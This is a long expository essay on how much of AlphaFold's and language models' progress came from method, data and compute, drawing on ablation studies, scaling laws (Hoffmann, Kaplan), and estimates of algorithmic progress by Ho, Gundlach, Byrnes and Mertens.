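DeepMind built both versions of AlphaFold. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives the 2020 summed scores, measured relative to the average entry, as 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up, a group entered as BAKER. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. Both figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* says that one assessor, Nick Grishin, thought DeepMind's group, whose entry was anonymous, was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Demis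 Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 begins with a step that involves no learning. Standard programs search databases for sequences related to the target and line them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each relative and one column for each position in the chain. Giving the network this alignment relies on the biological fact that related proteins usually share a shape. If a relative's structure is already known, the program can also supply it as a template.

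The alignment goes into a network called the Evoformer, which has 48 blocks. The network keeps two tables, one based on the alignment and one with an entry for every pair of positions, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. The updates use attention, a mechanism from language models that lets the network learn how much each entry should take from every other entry. Attention is general-purpose, but the designers used geometry to decide which entries should exchange information. If position A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A cannot be more than 11 from C. The Evoformer therefore updates the entry for each pair using the entries for the other two sides of such triangles. This design makes the distance rule easy to learn but does not enforce it.

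A structure module then turns the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece floating freely in space, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them over several rounds. Its version of attention gives the same result however the whole protein is turned, so the network does not have to learn that a rotated protein is still the same protein. This is built-in geometry, and so is the measure of error used in training:

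error = average over k and i of min(c, distance between xᵢ as seen from piece k and its true position as seen from the true piece k)

Here xᵢ is the position of atom i, and c is a cap that limits the influence of very large errors. Because the measure uses each atom's position relative to every piece, it penalises a mirror image of the right shape, which a comparison of distances alone would not detect.

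The program feeds its output back through the whole network up to three more times. This step, called recycling, is a general technique, and similar ones are used in computer vision. After the last pass, the program uses a hand-written physics formula, the Amber force field, to correct impossible bonds and overlaps. Jumper and colleagues found that this removes distracting flaws but does not make the prediction more accurate.

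Most of the training procedure is general-purpose too. The network learned from laboratory structures released before May 2018, while also filling in hidden entries in the alignments, much as a language model fills in missing words. DeepMind then used a trained network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 sequences with no known structure, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mix of three quarters predictions and one quarter laboratory structures. This method improved accuracy considerably. Unlike self-play in Go, it has no rules to determine whether an answer is right, so it relies on the first network's confidence being a good guide.

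### What the ablations found

Jumper and colleagues also retrained the network without various components and found that several of the most elaborate ones were replaceable. The Evoformer has two kinds of triangle update, and the network still produced highly accurate structures with either one alone, though it did better with both. Removing the structure module's special attention mechanism barely reduced accuracy as long as recycling stayed on. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who reviewed the paper, called this the paper's most "mind-blowing" aspect in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021).

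The sequence data show a similar pattern. Two of the databases, BFD and MGnify, consist largely of sequences from environmental samples such as soil and seawater. Jumper and colleagues ran the finished system on the CASP14 proteins without one or both of them. The average score fell by 0.4 points without BFD, 0.7 without MGnify and 6.1 without either. Adding either database first therefore raises the score by more than 5 points, and adding the other then raises it by less than 1. Their Shapley shares are 2.9 points for BFD and 3.2 for MGnify, though the single removals alone would suggest that neither matters much.

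Most proteins' scores hardly changed in this test, while a few fell by more than 20 points. Accuracy drops sharply when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and adding more beyond 100 improves it little. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs the related sequences to find the rough shape but can refine it without them.

*Starting at Go* interprets the ablations as showing many mechanisms whose contributions largely add up to the whole. That is hard to reconcile with the results for the databases, or with the finding that the attention mechanism matters only when recycling is off. The parts overlap a good deal, so the ablations cannot be used to divide AlphaFold's performance into percentages for biology and learning.

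### Retraining on fewer and less varied structures

DeepMind did not release AlphaFold 2's training code, so a group of academic and industry researchers rebuilt it. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) trained their copy from scratch on about 132,000 distinct laboratory structures, plus predicted ones. It scored 73.8 on protein domains from the 2022 contest, close to AlphaFold 2's 74.6, according to *OpenProteinSet*.

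Ahdritz and colleagues retrained the network on random samples of the laboratory structures, without any predicted ones. They scored the results with lDDT, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby atoms. The network reached 0.83 with all the data and passed 0.81 with 10,000 protein chains, 7.6% of the total. With only 1,000 chains, it reached 0.64, slightly above the median of 0.62 that the first AlphaFold achieved at CASP13 after training on more than 100,000 chains.

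This is strong evidence that the new design learns far more from each structure, although the last comparison overstates the improvement. The 0.64 was measured on recently published proteins, which are easier on average than CASP targets. The small networks also kept their full alignments, so they drew on a very large library of sequences as well as the 1,000 structures.

Reducing the variety of the training structures harmed the network more than reducing their number. Biologists sort proteins into about 1,400 topologies, or basic arrangements of the chain. Training on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of these topologies gave a worse network than training on 5,000 chains picked at random. Ahdritz and colleagues also trained networks almost entirely on proteins made of helices (coils) or of sheets (strands lying side by side), and tested them on the same varied set.

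| Training structures | lDDT |
|---|---|
| All available topologies | 0.806 |
| Half of them | 0.786 |
| A tenth | 0.678 |
| A twentieth | 0.567 |
| Mostly helices | 0.689 |
| Mostly sheets | 0.713 |

The networks trained mostly on one type of shape still did fairly well on proteins containing both. They had seen a few examples of the other type, but a system that just looked up stored shapes would have done much worse.

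### Removing geometry and alignments

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain that they dropped much of the earlier geometry, partly because it suited only amino acids and partly because removing most of it from AlphaFold 2 had reduced accuracy only slightly. The new system has no rigid pieces and no built-in treatment of rotation. It learns about rotation from randomly rotated training examples, much as AlexNet learned from shifted and mirrored photographs. It uses diffusion, which image generators also use. The network is trained to recover the true positions of atoms after random noise has displaced them. To predict a structure, it starts from random positions and refines them step by step.

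The change had side effects. The network sometimes predicted neat structures for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape, so Abramson and colleagues added predictions from an earlier AlphaFold to its training data. It also sometimes produced the mirror image of a molecule. They penalised mirror images when ranking its predictions, but 4.4% of cases in one test still had the fault. Some structures also need extensive search at run time. For antibodies bound to their targets, accuracy was still improving after 1,000 runs of the network from different random starting points.

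AlphaFold 3 partly fits the claim that scale works better than built-in knowledge, but it kept the parts that draw most directly on biology. It processes pairs of residues largely as AlphaFold 2 did. It uses only four network blocks to process the alignment of related sequences, but its accuracy still falls when a protein has few known relatives.

ESMFold, which Meta released in 2022, predicts a protein's shape from a single sequence, without an alignment. It can do this because it is built on a language model trained to fill in hidden amino acids in millions of sequences. The network learns evolutionary information during training instead of getting it from an alignment for each protein, just as the searchless chess networks learned from the results of Stockfish's search. Later protein language models also include structural information in their vocabulary, according to *Does Learning Protein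 Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2026). Apple's SimpleFold also needs no alignment and has a simpler design than AlphaFold.

Searching for related protein sequences still helps when they exist. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* recommends AlphaFold 2 with a carefully prepared alignment for predicting a single structure, and a protein language model when there is no alignment or a huge number of proteins to process. At CASP16 in 2024, the highest-scoring group on single proteins, Yang-Server, used AlphaFold with carefully built alignments and did slightly better than AlphaFold 3 alone.

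### Shapes and drugs unlike the training data

The CASP16 overview *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most predictions for single proteins are now about as close to the measured shape as experimental error allows. Most of those targets had at least a distant relative with a known structure, and *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* advises caution with predictions for proteins that have none. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that for complexes of several proteins, even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy.

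Some proteins switch between two quite different shapes. To make CFold, researchers retrained AlphaFold 2 after removing alternative shapes from the training data. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that CFold predicted 57% of the missing shapes correctly, but that these involved small or moderate changes. It consistently failed on proteins that refold completely. When AlphaFold 2 itself predicts the alternative shape of such a protein, the reason may simply be that the shape was in its training data.

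The clearest evidence of memorisation comes from drug-like molecules. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix, on 2,600 complexes published after the systems' training data ended. They matched each complex to the training example with the most similar molecule in the most similar pocket. All four systems did well when the match was close and much worse when it was not. The unfamiliar cases were not physically harder. Older docking software, which fits a molecule into a pocket using physics-based scoring, handled them about as well as the familiar ones when given the protein's true shape.

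Škrinjar and colleagues also tried copying the molecule's position from the closest training example and adjusting it slightly. On familiar complexes, this came close to AlphaFold 3's performance. The comparison was unfair because the researchers used the true answer to choose which example to copy, but it shows how much a similar training example can help. Boltz-2, a newer system trained on more than 25,000 additional database entries, was no better on unfamiliar complexes.

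*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) is more favourable. AlphaFold 3 put 92% of the molecules in the right part of the binding site, against 80% for a docking program, and the co-folding systems could accurately place molecules unlike those in their training data. However, the test covered many new molecules but only one enzyme. In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (2026), Zhang, Friesner and colleagues tested Boltz on receptors from families absent from its training data. Boltz generally got the proteins right but often misplaced the drugs, and physics-based refinement corrected their positions to nearly experimental accuracy. Some of the researchers work for Schrödinger, which sells physics-based software, though the result agrees with the docking tests.

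Whether these networks have learned any physics depends partly on what counts as physics. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* reports that AlphaFold 2, given candidate shapes and no alignment, picked out good ones better than any specialised method entered in CASP14, so it must have learned something general about what a stable protein looks like. But a network can predict a protein's final shape without learning how the protein folds into it. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* found that AlphaFold 2 was right only 61% of the time on a two-way question about how proteins fold.

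### How much the public data explains

By 2021 the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, covered around 100,000 distinct proteins. Even at three months per protein, measuring them would have taken 25,000 years of work. The BFD collection alone held 2.2 billion protein sequences, which biologists had mostly gathered for other purposes. CASP, also a public institution, gave the field a test that nobody could train for by memorising the answers.

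AlphaFold 2's rivals had access to nearly all of this. The structures were public, and several other teams at CASP14 used BFD, so shared data cannot explain why AlphaFold 2's median error was a third of the next group's. Compute probably explains little of the gap. DeepMind's main training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, and OpenFold reached 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of its training time. Neither figure includes the many experiments behind the design. AlQuraishi thought academic groups would have needed at least five or six more years to match the system. The improvement between 2018 and 2020 therefore came mainly from a better method, and much of that method consisted of adapting general-purpose learning to what people knew about proteins.

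Deep learning has been less successful with RNA, which has far fewer known structures than proteins. At CASP16 the best deep-learning predictions of RNA were no better than those of traditional methods, and almost all entries were poor when no related structure was known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is the shortage of RNA structures. The Protein Data Bank had only 1,664 when Ahdritz and colleagues counted. But OpenFold performed respectably when trained on only 1,000 protein chains, so the number of structures cannot be the whole explanation. RNA structures may be less varied, their alignments may carry less information, or RNA may be harder to predict.

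AlphaFold needed machine learning to succeed, since decades of simulation and hand-designed scoring had not come close. It also needed the public structures and sequences, without which it would have had almost nothing to learn from. For drug molecules, it is still unclear how much progress depends on data and how much on method. The OpenBind project aims to measure 500,000 protein–drug complexes within five years. But Boltz-2's extra 25,000 entries did not help with unfamiliar complexes, so Škrinjar and colleagues expect progress to require better designs as well as more varied data.

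## Language-model pretraining: compute, algorithms and data

Language models learn from text, which people had already written in enormous quantities, whereas the archive of protein structures grew slowly because each structure took months of laboratory work. Text also needs no labels, because the model learns to predict the next word and the document already contains it. Developers could therefore enlarge their models and training sets together for years. Researchers disagree about how much of the progress came from this growth and how much from better methods or better text.

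### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. During pretraining it reads a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that really came next had probability p, the error at that point is

−ln p

and the loss is the average of these errors over the text. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. Training lowers the loss by backpropagation, just as it lowered AlexNet's error on photographs. Spelling and grammar bring the loss down a long way. To lower it further, the network has to pick up many of the facts and patterns of reasoning in the text.

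Until 2017 many of the best language models were LSTMs (short for "long short-term memory"). An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, so it easily loses a detail from far back. It is also slow to train, because it cannot start on a token until it has finished the one before. The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced that year, gives each token direct access to all the earlier ones. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that a token gives to token j is

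exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / (the sum of the same expression over all the tokens it can use)

where d is the length of the query and key lists. The network then averages the values v with these weights and passes the result on. In "Maria gave Tom the keys because she was leaving", the position of "she" can put most of its weight on "Maria". Nobody programs such links, because training sets the numbers that produce q, k and v. During training, all the positions in a passage can go through the network at once, which suits graphics chips.

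### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many trained models, that predicts the loss of a model nobody has trained yet. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 Transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion weights and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a network of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. With the fitted constants, the formula is

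L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Because the exponents are small, returns diminish steeply. Halving the second term takes about 8 times as many weights, and halving the third takes about 12 times as many tokens.

Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, where the 6 is the product of the 2 and the 3 in the AlexNet calculation. Halving both terms therefore takes about 90 times the compute. On a fixed compute budget, a larger network has to train on less text. The values of N and D that minimise L for a given C grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and C^(α/(α+β)), with exponents of roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Two other methods in the same paper give exponents within 0.01 of 0.5, so the usual summary is that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

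### What GPT-3 and Chinchilla changed

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had almost the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but over 100 times as many weights (175 billion). It could often do a new task, such as translating a sentence, when given a few worked examples in its input, whereas earlier systems usually needed further training for each task. Many laboratories concluded that larger models were worth their cost, and the scaling law of the time supported that conclusion. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

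That advice rested partly on a flaw in the experiments. A training program normally takes smaller and smaller steps toward the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's group planned every run for the same length and estimated the results of shorter training from the loss partway through, when the steps were still large. This made shorter training look worse than it would have been with its own schedule of step sizes. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this contributed to the mistaken conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of text. When they matched the schedule to the length of each run, the advantage of huge models trained on little text disappeared.

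They tested the new rule at full scale. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion weights. Chinchilla had a quarter of the weights, more than four times the text and about the same compute. The fitted formula predicts the following losses:

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total, with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
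| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher used 60% more compute than GPT-3, but the formula predicts almost no improvement, because Gopher's limited training text added five times as much to its predicted loss as its limited size. Chinchilla did better than Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-weight model on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, it scored 67.5%, over 7 points more than Gopher. DeepMind got this result by dividing the same compute budget better between model size and training text, without inventing a new kind of network. This counts as an improvement in method.

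Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per weight became the rule of thumb, up from between 1 and 2 for GPT-3 and Gopher, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Developers soon used far more tokens per weight, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. Meta's Llama 3 70B trained on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the amount Chinchilla's ratio gives, as *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the Chinchilla result, notes evidence that the best ratio is lower when the data is of higher quality.

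Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the most advanced language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000-fold in total. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying these two rates gives roughly 5, so most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending.

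### An estimate from 231 published models

Training compute is easy to count, but better methods have no natural unit. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, measured them by the compute they save, much as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for image recognition. They collected 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, with each model's loss on standard texts from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They then took the Chinchilla formula and replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow with the publication date Y:

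N_eff = N · e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(h(Y − Y₀))

If a model from 2022 has a lower loss than one from 2018 with the same N and D, the fit raises g or h to account for the difference. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months).

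If extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed more. A Shapley decomposition attributes 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms, depending on which two models are compared. Algorithms account for only 7% of the improvement from an early Transformer (2018) to GPT-3.

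The widely quoted figure of 22,000 is very uncertain. Over nine years, a halving every 14.3 months compounds to a saving of about 190 times, and a halving every 4.5 months to about 17 million. No comparison in the dataset directly shows a gain of even 10,000. Later models were usually also bigger, so the effects of time and scale are hard to separate in the fit. The fit also counts better training text as an algorithmic gain, because it cannot separate improvements in the text from improvements in how much a network learns from the same text.

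Another objection is that the formula treats all models from the same year as having equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some laboratories have better methods than others and choose their budgets accordingly. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most text, the fit will attribute some of the gains from those methods to the text and underestimate algorithmic progress. It will overestimate progress if better methods instead lead laboratories to use less text. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

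Ho and colleagues may have overestimated the rate of progress. Their fit puts the exponent β at 0.04, while controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. Their estimate of the rate divides by β, so a value nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. If the correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be about six years instead of eight months. Whitfill offers this calculation only as a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data. Six years is probably too long, because in experiments the design changes made between 2012 and 2023 together cut the compute needed nearly eightfold even in tiny networks, which is a halving time of less than four years.

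### Retraining the old designs

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researchers decide which method gets which budget. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a 2012-era LSTM, an early Transformer and a modern Transformer, and trained all three on the same web text. They also removed the modern Transformer's improvements one at a time.

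Most of these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains from the LSTM to the modern Transformer multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain from all the changes at once was 7.9, because the improvements overlap, as AlphaFold's components do. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied the 7.9 by estimates from other papers for three things they had not tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their weights on each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained if the true gain was 22,000.

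Their explanation is that the missing gains appear only at larger scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, subtracted an unavoidable loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve of the form A·C^(−a) to each family. The exponent a was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times the compute to match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶. (The first version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26.)

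Different exponents imply a gain that keeps growing. Setting the two fitted losses equal gives

compute-equivalent gain = k · C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ k · C^0.39

where C is the Transformer's compute and k is a constant. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale. That is nearly the case for the changes made to the Transformer after 2017, since the early version has an exponent of 0.089.

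The switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's is also a scale-dependent improvement, though it works differently. The two rules recommend similar model sizes at moderate compute budgets, so following Kaplan's wastes little compute there, and a laboratory that trained only small models would have had little reason to notice the mistake. At larger budgets, Kaplan's rule makes the model too big by a margin that grows with the budget. Ho and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla's rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of their time.

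Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, the change from LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule accounts for a factor of 352, Chinchilla's rule for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6, for a product of about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes, the move to Transformers and Chinchilla's rule, then receive 88%.

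The main weakness is how far the estimate extrapolates. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs. The 2023 compute budget is more than 100,000 times the level at which the gain was 29. When Gundlach and colleagues held the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because few people have studied how to train large ones. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simple training procedure, was much worse for Transformers than the usual choice, but better settings later removed most of the difference.

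The gain from mixture-of-experts networks may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites one study that estimates a gain of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20 times at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If it does, Gundlach and colleagues' constant factor of 2 is too low, and even more of the progress depended on scale.

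### How scale-dependence affects a measured rate of progress

When gains grow with compute, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same method but are trained with more compute each year. In this example, their efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

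Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks that Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time is mostly an effect of this kind. Suppose Transformers beat LSTMs by some factor at 2018 scale and by ten times that factor at 2025 scale, and nobody improves any method in between. In his view, their procedure would still show an extra tenfold gain for those years.

One reply in the discussion of his essay is that the procedure need not make this mistake, because many of the later models in the data are Transformers of various sizes and dates. If two of them used the same compute in different years and the later one was no better, the fit should show no progress between them. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted the data about as well as their preferred version. The data seem too noisy to settle the question, partly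 because later models tend to use more compute.

Apart from the Transformer itself, Byrnes guesses that better learning algorithms have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He contrasts this with a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which put algorithmic progress at a factor of about 4 a year, equivalent to 16,000 over seven years. Amodei may have meant only the recent rate, but Byrnes suspects that he was also counting some gains twice. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' capacity, fall to 40% after buying more chips because they are hard to coordinate, and then rewrite its software to get back to 60%. Its engineers may reasonably call the rewrite a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider who already counts the extra chips at 60% would count the gain twice by adding it. Published figures cited by a commenter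 on the essay give this some support, since large training runs used about 30% of their chips' capacity in 2019 and around 40% in 2024.

Byrnes has never trained a language model and calls himself a non-expert, so his numbers deserve less weight than his reasoning. Commenters also objected that Gundlach and colleagues did not test many of the techniques used in models with the best published methods, including Muon, a newer training procedure that may save a factor of 2 by itself. Gundlach replied that they had deliberately stopped their study at 2023.

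### The case for better data

Most measurements so far either hold the training text fixed or do not separate its effect from that of the methods. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Better data may explain much of the difference in efficiency.

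Supporters of this view, which spread in the second half of 2025, point out that Alibaba's Qwen3 does far better on tests than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having nearly the same architecture and training procedure. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's developers used more text and chose or generated much of it to resemble tasks that people want models to do, such as mathematics, programming and exam questions. Llama 2 might well do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but no popular benchmark tests that. Laboratories' spending also fits this view. Surge AI, which supplies training data written by people, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

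Neither point gives a measurement, since Qwen3 also used more compute. A cleaner test is to train old and new designs on old and new text with the same amount of compute. A small experiment of this kind appeared in September 2026, and Gundlach and colleagues cite it in their latest revision. The researchers took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained a model on every combination of recipe and text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest text collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The newest was UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier had filtered from a much larger web crawl. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice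 questions.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and better recipes gave 3.7. The researchers describe the two effects as mostly independent because adding them together explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap substantially. The researchers estimate a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44. Once the data has been improved, better recipes therefore multiply the gain by only about 1.25. When the contributions are measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged over the two possible orders, data accounts for roughly 70% of the joint gain.

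The experiment also shows how much a dataset's ranking depends on the test. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, code and court opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. That material probably helped little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and a programming test might have reversed the ranking.

The researchers doubt that their result holds for the largest models. A small network can store little, so its developers have to choose its text carefully, whereas a very large one can absorb poor text along with the good. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a model that trains for a long time has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Finally, many improvements to training recipes may be valuable mainly because they keep large runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Those problems are rare in runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, so an experiment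 at that scale shows almost none of their benefit.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri and Duchi, 2026) directly supports the first of these doubts. When compute was plentiful and text was scarce, training on unfiltered text worked best. Some of the 12-fold gain from data may therefore shrink as compute grows, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases. But filtering is only one way to improve data, and the experiment did not test newly written or generated text.

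### Distillation and synthetic data

Training text can also come from another model. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, as DeepMind's searchless chess network did with Stockfish. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 40% fewer weights. Epoch AI estimates that DistilBERT took 3% as much compute to train as BERT.

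Distillation saves compute for whoever trains the small model, but the usual calculation leaves out the compute used to train the large one. It also does not show that anyone could have reached the same performance without the large model. Distillation lets developers reproduce existing abilities with less compute, but does not by itself explain how the best models improve. A laboratory can still use an old model's output to train a stronger successor, and Microsoft relied heavily on synthetic text, written by other models, to train its Phi series.

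Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason for a separate trend, the roughly threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to run a model of a given quality. A commenter objected that inventing distillation should have given a single jump, after which small models would improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answered that this improvement is enough to explain the trend, because if the teacher gets better every year, a student with 40 billion weights can match last year's student with 100 billion, and the compute needed for a given quality keeps falling.

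Synthetic text also makes it harder to separate data from method. AlphaGo Zero's games were training data, but a learning algorithm and a search produced them, and most people would call that an advance in method. A mathematics problem that one language model writes for another is similarly hard to classify. Studies that classify synthetic text differently will attribute different shares of progress to data even when they agree on all the facts.

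Even without synthetic text, it can be hard to tell whether better algorithms or better data improved a model. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage, DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 needed about a tenth of the compute that two open model families from 2023 needed to reach the same score. A commenter argued to Byrnes that this was evidence of better algorithms, since Gopher's developers had used neither distillation nor text aimed at the test. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training collection held about 20 times as much text from books, which could also explain the difference.

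### Why some models are better than others

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from its training compute, its release period and the company that made it:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

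where y is the share of questions answered correctly, adjusted for guessing. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. The company explained at least 14%, and the release period only 3–10%, depending on the sample. In the full sample, 47% of the variation was left over as differences between individual models.

These percentages apply to differences in score between models in the sample, not to improvement over time. An improvement that every developer adopts at once raises all the scores, so it doesn't explain differences between models released together. The Transformer, for example, may account for most of the algorithmic progress since 2012, but it explains almost nothing here because nearly all the models use it. Compute could explain much of the difference in scores, since a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th.

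The same regression also estimates that improvements in methods common to all developers cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That is about 3.5 times a year, close to Ho and colleagues' rate. But the whole gain came between the first and second periods, so it does not look like a steady trend.

Mertens and colleagues compared two of the best models, Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times as much training compute. On the formula's logarithmic scale, scaling contributed +2.9 to the change in score, shared progress +0.7, company methods +0.3 and the individual model −1.3. More compute alone would therefore have produced the whole improvement. The lowest training compute with which a major developer reached 15% fell 50-fold, and shared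 progress and company methods contributed about equally to that fall. Compute figures for several of the largest models, including GPT-4.5, are outside estimates because their makers do not publish them. When the models with estimated figures are excluded, scaling is still the largest cause of progress among the best models.

### Which results conflict

The published gains in efficiency range from 7.5 to 22,000, but they have different starting points and measures.

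| Source | Starting point | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Models of 2014 | Loss on standard texts | 22,000 by 2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at small scale | LSTM | Loss, plus estimates from other papers | 76 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | LSTM | Loss | 3,360 at 2023 budgets |
| Crossed recipes and datasets | GPT-2 and OpenWebText | Ten benchmarks | About 15 by 2025 |
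| Mertens and colleagues | Models of 2022–23 | MMLU-Pro | 7.5 by 2024–25 |

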